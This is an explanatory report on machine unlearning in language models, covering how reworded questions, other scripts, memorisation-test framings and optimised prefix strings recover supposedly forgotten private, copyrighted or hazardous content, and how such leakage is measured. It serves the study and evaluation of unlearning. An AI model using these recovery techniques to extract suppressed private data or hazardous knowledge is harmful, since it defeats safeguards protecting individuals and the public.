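# Does it matter equally for privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge when an unlearned model answers a reworded question?

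## Why models are asked to forget, and how rewording brings content back

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that chosen data, facts or abilities no longer show in the model or its outputs. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trace the idea back more than two decades, to work on simple classifiers. They note that since about 2016 engineers and policymakers have looked to it as a way to honour the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. Demand has widened with language models, the programs behind chatbots. Private people want their details removed, authors and publishers want their text removed, and safety researchers want to remove anything that would help someone build a weapon.

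Unlearning rarely removes content completely. A model that refuses a question after unlearning will often answer the same question when it is reworded.

### What unlearning does to a model

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts these parameters on text so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Unlearning starts from the trained model. The developer assembles a forget set, which contains the examples given to the unlearning method as material to forget, and usually a retain set, which is a sample of what the model should still know. The method then adjusts the parameters again, which takes far less computation than retraining from scratch.

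The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. Training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts a text badly; gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. On its own this tends to wreck the model, so a common variant, gradient difference, looks for parameters that make

−L(forget set) + L(retain set)

as small as possible, where L is the average loss on each set. The first term shrinks as the model gets worse at the forget set, the second as it gets better at the retain set. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, tested both methods and two others, one of which trains the model to reply "I do not know the answer" to forget-set questions. All four cost the model some of its other abilities, and some models were producing gibberish after two passes over the forget set. Other methods work further inside the network: they push the model's internal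 representation of forget-set text towards a random direction, as Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a survey of the field.

A developer can't delete a training example from a model the way a company deletes a customer's row from a database. Bogen and colleagues stress that nobody can cleanly locate one example in the parameters, because training blends the whole dataset into the same numbers. The developer can delete the record from the training dataset and train a new model, but this is often prohibitively expensive for a large model, and thousands of people may request deletion.

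Even then, somebody has to decide what counts as "the record". If a woman asks the developer of an image model to delete her pictures, does that include family photos with other people in them, or photos where she is in the background?

### Removal and suppression

People use "unlearning" to mean either removal or suppression. Removal takes away the influence that training data had on the model's parameters. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a new text model without any data from one web domain, so those pages cannot have shaped its parameters. Suppression makes unwanted outputs less likely without showing that the underlying influence is gone. For example, an output filter checks each answer and blocks those with unwanted content, without changing the model.

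A filter can block a model's outputs, but it leaves the information in the parameters. Retraining the model without the deleted data removes that information, but the model can still produce something that resembles the data. For example, it may produce a particular phone number that appears nowhere in its training set, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

Most unlearning methods for language models are hard to classify as either removal or suppression. Gradient ascent changes the parameters, and Ren and colleagues classify it as removal because that is what its designers intend. Bogen and colleagues classify methods that steer or edit a finished model as suppression because no one can guarantee that they remove the content. The evidence so far favours the second view. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that no theory guarantees removal by gradient ascent, and they cite an experiment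 by Schwarzschild and others in which a model that fails a full question from the forget set correctly answers a fragment of it.

A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model has forgotten something. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *K-Bench* that asking one question and reading one answer cannot show whether a model has lost a secret or still has it and declines to state it.

### The same question in other words

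Suppose a developer trains a model on a short biography of Ilse Marwood, a fictional novelist whose father kept a lighthouse. The developer then runs an unlearning method with a forget set that contains the question "What was the profession of Ilse Marwood's father?" When a user types that question, the model politely replies that it has no information about this person. A second user types "How did Ilse Marwood's father earn his living?" and learns that he was a lighthouse keeper.

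The second user did nothing clever and just asked the same question in different words. Paraphrase leakage is the recovery of supposedly forgotten content through rewording. Here the question was reworded, but the rewording can also be in the answer, when a model that no longer reproduces a passage gives its content in fresh words.

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, describe how an unlearned model may fail on "When was Stephen King born?" and still give the right year in a fill-in-the-blank sentence or a multiple-choice question. They explain that some methods train the model to refuse, but it learns to refuse only when the text looks like a question-and-answer exchange, so it still fills in the blank. Gradient ascent instead lowers the probability of the string "1947" in texts about King, which affects both the question and the fill-in-the-blank sentence.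 But the correct output in a multiple-choice test may be the letter A, which the unlearning never made less likely. One of the refusal methods they tried had almost no effect on multiple-choice answers.

Writing a question in a different script can be enough to bring back content that a model seemed to have forgotten. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that a model unlearned in English passed the forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi written in its own script. Rephrasing a question can have a similar effect for scientific claims. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), error rates were high on the questions used for unlearning but dropped sharply on equivalent questions phrased differently.

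Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Cascade* that closely resembles the Marwood case. Their model declined to name a fictitious author born in Seoul, but it gave the name, Tae-ho Park, when the prompt added that the user was testing memorization and wanted the exact answer. They describe such recoveries as rare, which is consistent with their figures, but this one occurred with a method they designed to limit recovery under rewording.

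Bringing back supposedly unlearned information seems to take very little skill. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found questions that did so using only what a well-meaning English speaker might type, with no access to the parameters and no strings of gibberish. They also complain that most unlearning papers never state a threat model, which would specify who is trying to recover the content and with what access, knowledge and number of attempts. Without one, nobody can tell what a claim of successful unlearning covers.

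### Three reasons to make a model forget

The first reason to make a model forget is that someone has asked for their personal data to be deleted. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand this of companies, with exceptions. Lawyers still dispute how far this right extends to trained models, though unlearning researchers commonly assume that it covers them. Maini and colleagues consider a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and about whom a model can answer questions. Their test set, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), contains 20 question-and-answer pairs on each of 200 invented authors. A model trained on all of them must then forget 2, 10 or 20 authors and remember the rest. Because the authors are invented, the researchers know that the model learned about them only from these question-and-answer pairs.

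Copyright complaints come from authors and publishers who object to models reproducing their work. Some have gone to court, including the New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. The usual test set for copyright is *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), where the material to forget is either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. It scores six properties, including whether the model can still continue a passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an outsider can detect that the text was in the training data. *MUSE* fits copyright only loosely, because Lee and colleagues also had privacy requests in mind when they built it.

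Unlearning hazardous knowledge is meant to deny a dangerous capability to a determined person. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get round the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that unlearning makes a model safer even when a prompt gets round its refusals, because the knowledge is no longer there to extract. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, with 4,157 questions in the original paper and 3,668 according to *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025). The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, and most concern offensive knowledge. The makers filtered out sensitive and export-controlled information to lower the risk that publishing the test would help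 an attacker.

Yu and colleagues observe in *K-Bench* that these three sets dominate the field, and researchers often run a single method on all of them. Choi, Yang and Park (2026) do so in *SAUL*, as does *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), which pairs MUSE with copyrighted text and WMDP with hazardous knowledge, much as above. Although each set has its own scoring, low scores on different sets look like the same achievement, and the scores don't measure how much harm a leak would do, or to whom.

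### The question

Suppose one developer uses an unlearning method to remove a private person's medical history from a model, another to remove a novel, and a third to remove laboratory procedures for growing a pathogen. Afterwards, all three models refuse every original question but answer one in ten of the reworded ones. Does the equal rate of recovery mean that unlearning has failed to the same degree in all three cases?

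"The same amount" has to be counted carefully, because a model trained without the forget set might also get a few of those answers right, by guessing or from other sources. Assuming the developers have counted properly, researchers already lean toward different views on what should follow.

Ye and colleagues want unlearning to hold however a question is worded, because an attacker can try endless forms. This would set one demanding standard for every use. Bogen and colleagues argue that methods need separate evaluation for each domain, since general claims miss features of particular legal and policy regimes. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may require only that outputs be suppressed.

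That ordering is hard to reconcile with the attacker Ye and colleagues describe. The person who wants the laboratory procedures is also the one most likely to keep rewording the question until the model answers.

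## Reworded questions, reworded answers and how leakage is measured

When researchers report that an unlearned model still answers one in ten reworded questions, the figure depends on what they reworded and how they counted. Paraphrase leakage can mean that the model answers a reworded question or that it gives the unlearned answer in different words, and a tester who checks for one can miss the other.

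### Four combinations of question and answer

Suppose Ilse Marwood's biography contains the sentence "Her father was a lighthouse keeper", and the forget set includes a question about his profession. The question and the model's answer can each keep the original wording or change it.

| | Answer in the original words | Answer in other words |
|---|---|---|
| Original question: "What was the profession of Ilse Marwood's father?" | "Her father was a lighthouse keeper." | "He tended the lamp that warned ships off the rocks." |
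| Reworded question: "How did Ilse Marwood's father earn his living?" | "Her father was a lighthouse keeper." | "He looked after a beacon on the coast." |

A test that repeats the forget-set question and looks for the forget-set answer covers only the top left cell.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, give an example from the bottom row. Their model was supposed to forget an invented author who writes French literature. It wrongly answered "travelogue" to the original question about the author's genre, but answered "French literature" when asked for which genre the author is best recognised.

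*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for the top right cell. Asked about another invented author, the original model answered that she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, it answered the same question with "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and ROUGE-L, a common score for how many words two texts share in the same order, fell from 1.00 to 0.20. Both drops look like forgetting, but the new answer still gives the language she writes in.

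The gap between the two columns depends on the content. There are few ways to reword a birth year, but a model can retell a chapter of a novel without repeating any of its sentences.

*MUSE*, the news and books test from the previous section, has separate scores for different parts of the table. For the verbatim score, the tester gives the model the opening of a forget-set passage and measures how closely its continuation matches the real one. This is the top left cell. For the knowledge score, the tester asks questions about the content and compares the replies with short reference answers. The articles themselves don't contain these questions, so the score belongs to the bottom row. Since a reference answer is usually just a keyword or two, a reply can score well whether or not the sentence around the keyword copies the article, and the score therefore mixes the two bottom cells. (*MUSE*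 also has a privacy score, which matters for deletion requests.)

The two scores can differ sharply. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports results for many methods on the BBC news articles. Before unlearning, the model scored 58.4 for verbatim recall and 63.9 for knowledge. One method brought verbatim recall down to 1.2 but left knowledge at 54.6, so the model could hardly recite the articles but could still answer most questions about them. Plain gradient ascent scored zero on both, but it also scored zero on questions about articles the model was supposed to remember, so it had broken the model.

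### Why suppressing one sentence promotes another

Reworded answers are partly a side effect of unlearning. A language model gives every possible continuation a probability, and the probabilities must add up to one, so if training lowers the probability of one answer, the probability of others has to rise.

A little mathematics shows which ones. The model gives each candidate v a raw score z(v), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities π(v), by dividing e^z(v) by the sum of e^z over all candidates. Gradient ascent lowers the logarithm of the target's probability. One step of size η changes the scores like this:

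z(target) falls by η × (1 − π(target))

z(v) rises by η × π(v), for every other candidate v

The score of every other candidate therefore rises in proportion to its current probability, so likely alternatives gain much more than unlikely ones. If a model has learned a fact, the most likely alternatives to one true sentence tend to be other sentences that state the same fact.

Suppose a hypothetical model has only three possible answers and gives the original sentence 60% of the time, a rewording of it 30% and a wrong answer 10%. After one step with η = 1, the probabilities are 44%, 44% and 12%, and after a second they are 23%, 64% and 13%. The original sentence has lost more than half its probability, but the model still gives the correct fact 87% of the time, down from 90%. Real models choose word by word and share parameters among all candidates, so their numbers will differ, but the same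 pressure toward rewordings acts on them.

Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect, a term borrowed from research on fine-tuning. They tested for it by making a small Llama model unlearn 10% of the invented authors in TOFU. They first collected many possible answers from the original model, grouped them by likelihood, and had a second language model rate how close each was in meaning to the forget-set answer. The most likely answers were the closest. During unlearning, the probability of this group rose at first under both gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler variant that eases off on examples whose probability has already fallen. The effect faded under gradient ascent, which eventually wrecked the model, but lasted under NPO. The NPO model's final answers were much closer in meaning to the forgotten ones than those of a model trained without the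 forget set, so the author who "mainly writes in English" was one case among several.

Pushing the target's probability down further doesn't necessarily help. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), each further push moves probability from almost everything else to the most likely candidate, and this squeeze gets stronger as the target becomes less likely.

The effect depends on the model having good alternatives to begin with. *ReLearn* (2025) describes a Llama model that spread its probability over several plausible words. Suppressing the most likely word made the second most likely word the top choice, which sometimes produced a sensitive answer. More training suppressed that word too, until the model chose words at random. A Gemma model that had put nearly all its probability on one word went straight to choosing words at random.

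One remedy is to suppress the model's own confident answers together with the forget-set answer. When Li and colleagues did this, the probabilities of the target and its likely neighbours fell together. On standard TOFU scores, the advantage over NPO was often small (0.61 against 0.58 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness for the smallest model), but those scores are poor at detecting reworded answers.

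Word-overlap scores are a general problem here. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) compared ROUGE-L with human judgments of 360 answers from unlearned models and found poor agreement. A language model that read the question, the reference answer and the reply agreed with people almost perfectly. Measuring the right-hand column of the table therefore requires a language model used in this way, or a human reader.

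### Average, worst case and repeated attempts

If a tester rewords one question ten ways and the model gives the answer it was meant to forget in response to one of them, the result could be counted as 10% leakage or as complete failure.

Write r = 1 for a rewording that brings the content back and r = 0 for one that doesn't. With n rewordings, there are two obvious measures:

average recovery = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

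worst-case recovery = the largest of r₁, r₂, …, rₙ

The average here is 10% and the worst case is 100%. To score a whole forget set, the tester takes the mean of either measure over all its questions. Average recovery describes a user who asks once in a randomly chosen wording, while worst-case recovery describes one who tries every rewording on the list. Adding rewordings can raise the worst-case figure but never lower it, so it means little unless the tester also reports how many there were.

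Most people who want an answer are somewhere in between: they try a few times and give up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

recovery within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02, a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time. The chance of at least one success is about 18% after ten attempts, passes 50% at the 35th, and reaches about 98% after 200. A leak that looks negligible in a single attempt is therefore close to certain for someone who spends an afternoon asking or uses a script.

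The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one failure doesn't affect the next. Neither assumption is safe. If the developer has set the model to always choose the most likely word, asking the same question 200 times produces the same answer each time. Similar rewordings also tend to fail together. But a person who learns from failed attempts can do better than the formula predicts. So can one who mixes very different kinds of rewording, because a set with a few strong rewordings is more likely to succeed at least once than a uniformly mediocre set with the same average chance.

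Averaging over questions causes the biggest error, because the same average can result from very different patterns of leakage. Suppose attempts to recover the 100 facts in a forget set succeed 2% of the time on average. If every fact leaks on 2% of attempts, 200 attempts at each will recover about 98 of them. If two facts leak every time and the rest never do, 200 attempts at each will recover only those two, the same as one attempt would.

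Measurements fall between these extremes. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, asked unlearned models the same question 200 times, without rewording it, and let the model pick its words at random according to their probabilities, as deployed chatbots commonly do. If c of the n answers leak, the chance that a random batch of k contains at least one leak is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

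where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 leaks in 200 answers, a batch of ten contains one 19% of the time. Counting this way for each question separately avoids having to assume that all questions are alike.

On TOFU, a model unlearned with NPO leaked in 21% of single answers, 48% of batches of eight and 75% of batches of 128. With the 21% average, the simple formula would predict 84% for a batch of eight. The gap most likely arises because some questions leak readily and others hardly at all. Reisizadeh and colleagues fit the results with a curve in which the share of content still hidden shrinks as a power of k, far more slowly than the exponential decline in the formula. When they set the model to choose its words almost deterministically, extra attempts added very little leakage.

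Repeated attempts also produce correct answers by luck. In the same experiment, a model trained without the forget set scored 17% with one attempt and 62% with 128. One of the news questions was about which number would replace 666 on a Polish bus line. A model that had never seen the article guessed the right answer, 669, within 64 attempts.

### How much rewording recovers

The evidence on how much rewording brings back comes from tests that vary different things, and the results differ accordingly.

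Ye and colleagues, whose Stephen King example appeared in the previous section, varied the form of the task. Their test set, ORT, covers 200 famous people whom the models had learned about in ordinary training. It tests the same kind of knowledge in four forms: a plain question, a sentence with a gap, a multiple-choice question, and a question whose answer the model has to spell out letter by letter. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model assigned to the correct answer.

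| | Plain question | Fill in the gap | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 46.1 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 42.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5 | 39.5 | 57.2 | 36.3 |
| NPO | 24.5 | 36.1 | 57.5 | 35.1 |
| Training to refuse | 19.3 | 51.1 | 67.4 | 34.3 |
| Redirection (ROCR) | 13.1 | 31.3 | 54.0 | 30.3 |

Training the model to refuse cut the probability by 58% on plain questions but by only 6% on multiple choice. The multiple-choice column slightly exaggerates the problem, because if there are four options, a model with no knowledge of the answer will still put about a quarter of its probability on the right letter, but 67.4% is far above that. ROCR, the method Ye and colleagues propose, edits the parameters so that the model treats one person as another (King as Donald Trump, for instance). It did best in every column but still left more than half the probability on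 the right letter.

The drop is only informative when compared with the change in knowledge the model was supposed to keep. On a second model, Mistral, gradient ascent cut the probability of spelled-out answers by 55% for people the model was supposed to forget, but also by 42% for people it was supposed to remember.

These are large changes of form, and few users will ask a chatbot to spell out its answer. Plain rewording is a milder test, and its results are less clear. Wang and colleagues tested 13 unlearning methods on a test set they built, called UGBench. When a Llama model had to forget 5% of the TOFU authors, gradient ascent left the correct answer with a probability of 83% on the original questions and 60% on reworded ones. On Harry Potter questions the figures were 69% and 66%, so rewording did not increase leakage on this measure. Most of the methods had barely removed the answers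 to the original questions, probably because Wang and colleagues tuned each one to keep the model useful. A model trained without the forget set gave the correct answer a probability of 20% or less on all four sets of questions.

They also measured how likely the model was to give the answer in other words (the right-hand column of the table). For six methods, this probability was 9% to 18% on the original questions, and rewording the question as well raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. So in this experiment, someone who asked in the original words could already get the reworded answer.

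UGBench also goes beyond paraphrase. For example, it tests whether a model meant to forget that Prince William is Prince Charles's son can still give the birthday of Prince Charles's son. After gradient ascent, a smaller model's answers to such questions matched the reference almost perfectly. A developer may well want to remove these answers, but they require the model to combine facts, so a high score on them doesn't show how the model handles reworded questions.

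Averages like these hide the occasional rewording that recovers an answer, which a worst-case test is designed to catch. Singh and colleagues wrote 100 questions on five lesser-known historical topics, among them the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland, and had three small language models produce 15 rewordings of each. They asked every rewording twice, once alone and once after three unrelated questions with their answers, which encourages a model to keep answering. They counted a fact as forgotten only if every version failed to recover it. Compared with asking each question once, this raised measured recovery by up to 43 percentage points for unlearned models.

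The same procedure also raised the score of the original model, which had not undergone unlearning, by 31 points. Much of the unlearned model's increase must therefore come from giving any model more chances, and some of it from the added example questions.

Leakage varied widely between methods. In a second experiment with nine rewordings per question, a model that had to forget ten famous people gave away 79% of the answers before unlearning, 75% after training to refuse, 50% after NPO and 6% after JensUn, the method Singh and colleagues introduce. JensUn trains the model towards the fixed reply "No idea" with a bounded loss, which limits the damage to everything else the model has learned. For the historical questions, Singh and colleagues added five rewordings of each question to the training data, all different from those in the test, and leakage was 6% after NPO and zero after JensUn.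 This suggests that training on several wordings protects against new ones, although the two experiments also used different models and different facts.

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 types of paraphrase, each making one kind of grammatical change. In all three model families tested, changes to modal verbs (words such as "can" and "would") left the forgotten answer most accessible. Turning a question into a request also ranked high. In one case, "Tell me the full name of the author" left the correct answer with a probability of 0.83 after unlearning, while a question that only swapped the order of the author's birthplace and birth date left it with 0.62.

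They extended the comparison to 174 combinations of language and script. To compare the methods fairly, they stopped each one once it had removed about 95% of what the model had gained from the forget set in the language of unlearning, then tested the other languages. When only the question changed language, three methods still removed between 91% and 96% on average. When both question and answer changed, RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set, removed 64%. In RMU's worst language, the model kept 75% of its access to what it had learned from the forget set.

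Those percentages are shares of what the model could do in each language before unlearning, which was often very little. Learning the facts in one language had raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in that language, but by only 0.09 on average when both question and answer were in another, and three quarters of that smaller gain is very little. There are bad exceptions, though. In one Hindi example, unlearning with questions in Latin letters lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.54 to below 0.001 for a question in that script, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 for the same question in Hindi script.

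### Methods that rewording does not affect

Unlearned models don't always leak when questions are reworded. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, leave the model's parameters unchanged and intervene while it is answering. A small separate program converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its topic. If the result is close enough to the forget set, the method rotates the model's internal state away from the forgotten content. Otherwise the model runs as usual. Rewording the queries made no measurable difference. That fits the design, because the program produces similar numbers for texts on the same topic, however they are phrased.

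Leakage also depended on what happened after the gate recognised a question. When Turani and colleagues kept the same gate but replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse, the replies overlapped far more with the forgotten answers (a ROUGE-L score of 0.80, against 0.50 with the rotation).

This method suppresses the forgotten content but leaves it in the parameters, and Turani and colleagues present the method as one for models whose parameters stay private. A model can therefore withhold that content however a question is reworded, even though it still stores all of it.

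### When a test misleads

Thaker and colleagues, who criticised the field's lack of threat models, pointed out that even a cruder gate, a keyword filter, can do well on TOFU without removing any knowledge from the model. The filter looks for the names of the authors to be forgotten and withholds the answer when it finds one.

Ordinary rewordings won't expose such a filter, because they usually keep the name. "How did Ilse Marwood's father earn his living?" triggers it just as the original question does. A tester has to refer to her another way, perhaps as the novelist who grew up beside a lighthouse on a certain island, and ask for a fact that doesn't include her name. Wang and colleagues do a version of this in UGBench, using "Charles Philip Arthur George" in place of "Prince Charles". Even a test set with hundreds of rewordings can miss the filter if they all contain the same name.

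Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and find leakage where there is none, because the question supplied the answer. A model with no information about Ilse Marwood may still answer yes to "Wasn't Ilse Marwood's father a lighthouse keeper?" Yes-or-no questions are a risk even without the hint, since random guessing would get about half of them right, and Singh and colleagues note that many TOFU questions have this form.

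Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined this problem for stronger attacks than rewording. In one attack, a computer searches for a string of 100 tokens (words or word fragments) that, when placed before a question, makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Earlier researchers had used such strings to score about 55% on the biology questions of WMDP, the multiple-choice set on hazardous knowledge. Feng and colleagues calculated how much information those correct answers contain. Each answer is a choice among four letters, or 2 bits, so 55% of roughly 1,300 answers come to about 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so in principle the string itself could have supplied the answers.

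To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, and searched for a string that worked on that model. Then they placed the string before the same questions and gave them to the ordinary version of the model, which had not been trained on the questions or put through unlearning. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 54%. A test that counted this rise as recovered knowledge would be wrong, because no knowledge had been removed from this model. Some doubt remains, because the string may also have helped the model use biology it had partly learned.

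The test format also distorts the results. When Feng and colleagues scored an unlearned model by its most likely answer letter, an attack almost restored the model's original accuracy. The same attack achieved little when the model had to write out the answer. In another experiment, they turned TOFU into multiple-choice questions and trained a model that predates TOFU on some of them. The model got better at questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known, presumably because the right options had something in common that the wrong ones lacked.

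Feng and colleagues conclude that a test should add as little information as possible and resemble the way people will use the model. A plain rewording meets both criteria better than an optimised string, since a dozen ordinary words leave little room to include the answer. Testers can still give the answer away by accident, for instance when they ask a language model for rewordings and it adds a helpful detail. They can catch most of these cases by checking whether a model that never saw the forget set can answer the same rewordings.

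## What an unlearned model should be compared with

A model trained without Ilse Marwood's biography may still output that her father kept a lighthouse, because a newspaper profile in its training data mentioned it. If an unlearned model gives that answer to a reworded question, the unlearning may have failed, or it may have worked as the developer intended. To find out which, a tester needs another model for comparison, and researchers disagree on which one to use.

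### Two reference models

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals. "Untraining" reverses the effect of training on the particular examples in the forget set. An untrained model should match the retrained reference, the model that would have resulted from training without the forget set. "Unlearning", in the paper's narrower sense, treats the forget set as a sample of some subject or behaviour and aims to remove all of it. The unlearned model should behave like one that has never seen any example of the subject, in the forget set or elsewhere. This report calls that comparison model the subject-free reference.

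If D is the training data, S the forget set and S_full every example of the subject in D, then

retrained reference = a model trained on D without S

subject-free reference = a model trained on D without S_full

The retrained reference and the subject-free reference are the same only if the forget set contains every example of the subject. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset of many circles and few stars, where the forget set consists of two circles and one star. The retrained reference still recognises the two circles, because it learned about circles from the remaining ones, but it gets the star wrong. The subject-free reference gets every circle and every star wrong.

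A reference model trained without any material on a subject is harder to define, because nobody can list every passage in a web-sized dataset that bears on that subject. Triantafillou and colleagues also accept that some general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, come from so many different examples that there may be no natural set of examples to leave out of training.

### How close is close enough

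Training involves chance. The parameters start from random values and the examples arrive in random order, so two retraining runs on the same data produce slightly different models. The formal definition of untraining therefore compares probabilities. For every set R of possible models, it requires

Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. In words, take any property that a finished model can have, such as answering "lighthouse keeper" when asked about Marwood's father. The unlearning method must produce models with that property about as often as retraining does. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra difference. If both are zero, the two procedures produce models with exactly the same probabilities.

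Because the condition applies in both directions, a model can also violate it by failing on something the retrained reference gets right. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, quantify this for models that predict the properties of crystals. Suppose the retrained reference has an expected error of 0.1 on a deleted record, on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that raises the error to 0.5 can't meet the condition with δ = 0 unless ε is at least log 5, or about 1.6, which is loose enough to let probabilities differ fivefold.

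### When the fact survives elsewhere

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built *DUSK*, a test in which some facts survive the deletion. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them, each in its own style, such as a set of interviews or a ranked list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 who appear nowhere else. The task is to delete one document. The table gives word-overlap scores, out of 100, for answers to questions about the professors in that document.

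| | Only in the deleted document | In all five documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 |
| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 |

The retrained reference lost nearly everything about the 12 professors and almost nothing about the 60. It still answers questions about the 60 correctly, in wording drawn from the other four documents. This is the correct result if the goal was to delete the document, but a failure if the goal was to remove the model's knowledge of these professors. A reference retrained without any documents about them would presumably score about 5 on all of them.

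Compared with the retrained reference model, all nine unlearning methods that Jeung and colleagues tested left too much of the information found only in the deleted document and removed much of the information that the other documents supported.

### Excess leakage

Excess leakage measures the part of a leak that comes from incomplete untraining:

excess leakage = residual leakage − what the retrained reference reveals under the same questions

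Suppose an unlearned model answers 30% of reworded questions correctly. If the retrained reference answers 28% correctly, excess leakage is 2 percentage points, and other documents or lucky guesses could account for nearly all the correct answers. If the retrained reference answers only 2%, excess leakage is 28 points, and nearly all the correct answers depend on the forget set.

Suppose that a subject-free reference would get 2% right by guessing in both cases. Both unlearned models are 28 points above it, so a developer who had to remove the subject has failed equally in both cases. A developer who had to delete certain documents has almost succeeded in one case and clearly failed in the other.

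The (ε, δ) condition gives a similar verdict. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a retrained reference that answers 28% of the time allows the unlearned model to answer between about 25% and 31% of the time, so 30% is acceptable. A retrained reference that answers 2% of the time allows at most 2.2%. To accept 30% there, ε would have to be at least 2.7, because the ratio is 15 to 1. (A model that passes on this one property could still fail on others.)

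Two models can have similar average scores while answering different questions correctly. If the retrained reference answers 28 of 100 questions and the unlearned model answers 30 others, the scores differ by only 2 points, but all 30 answers may have come from the forget set. A tester should therefore compare the models question by question, with the same number of attempts for each. In the repeated-sampling experiment described earlier, the NPO model scored 4 points higher than the retrained one when both had one attempt, and 13 points higher when both had 128. Comparing 128 attempts at the NPO model with one attempt at the reference would have given a difference of 58 points.

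### Which facts disappear on retraining

Whether retraining removes something depends mostly on how much else in the training data supports it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measure this by comparing models that trained on a text with models that didn't:

memorization of x = average accuracy on x with x in the training data − average accuracy on x without it

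The researchers trained 400 small models on random quarters of each dataset, so that every text was in the training data of some models and missing from others. A text's score is the average accuracy of the models trained on it minus that of the other models, where accuracy is the share of words or word fragments in the text that a model predicts correctly. An old press release in capital letters scored 0.65, a news report about a suspended Texas student 0.28, and a formulaic notice about share options 0.04. Deleting one such notice changes very little, because the model learns the same wording from the many near-copies that remain.

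A model can therefore recite a text that has a low score. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) reports that near-duplicates sharply reduce this score even though people can still extract the texts almost word for word. The score measures wording, so a high score doesn't prove that the facts in a text will vanish when the text is deleted. Deleting one of the *DUSK* documents should remove its phrasing, but the facts about the 60 shared professors stay.

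Reworded questions require a related measure, cross-influence, which is the effect of one training example on the model's performance on a different example. The idea extends to the effect of a whole forget set on a list of rewordings. Suppose the original model answered 90% of the rewordings, the retrained reference answers 28% and the unlearned model answers 30%. The forget set accounted for 62 percentage points, and unlearning removed 60 of them. The remaining 2 points of the forget set's influence are the excess leakage.

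If a training example has little influence on how the model handles that example or others, retraining without it would hardly change the model, so the correct way to untrain it is to leave the model alone. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that most unlearning runs on TOFU hardly changed the model's internal structure, by the paper's measure. It warns that this could mean either that the examples were correctly untrained or that the subject wasn't removed. Testers have to look at the model's answers to tell which.

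A model may still be able to predict deleted information when very little related data remains. Polat and colleagues deleted records from artificial datasets and retrained models on the rest. When one closely related record remained, the typical error was about an eighth of what it was when none did. These were simple numerical models, so the figure won't apply to text, but the result suggests why it matters so much whether a fact is mentioned once or twice.

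Triantafillou and colleagues also question whether the squeezing effect, where suppressing one sentence promotes its rewordings, is a flaw in NPO. Perhaps NPO only untrains particular sentences, and critics are blaming it for not removing the underlying fact. That would be a good defence if other documents contained the fact. But in the TOFU experiment that demonstrated the effect, only the forget set contained the facts about the fictional authors, so NPO failed against either reference.

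### Should "unlearning" mean only one of them?

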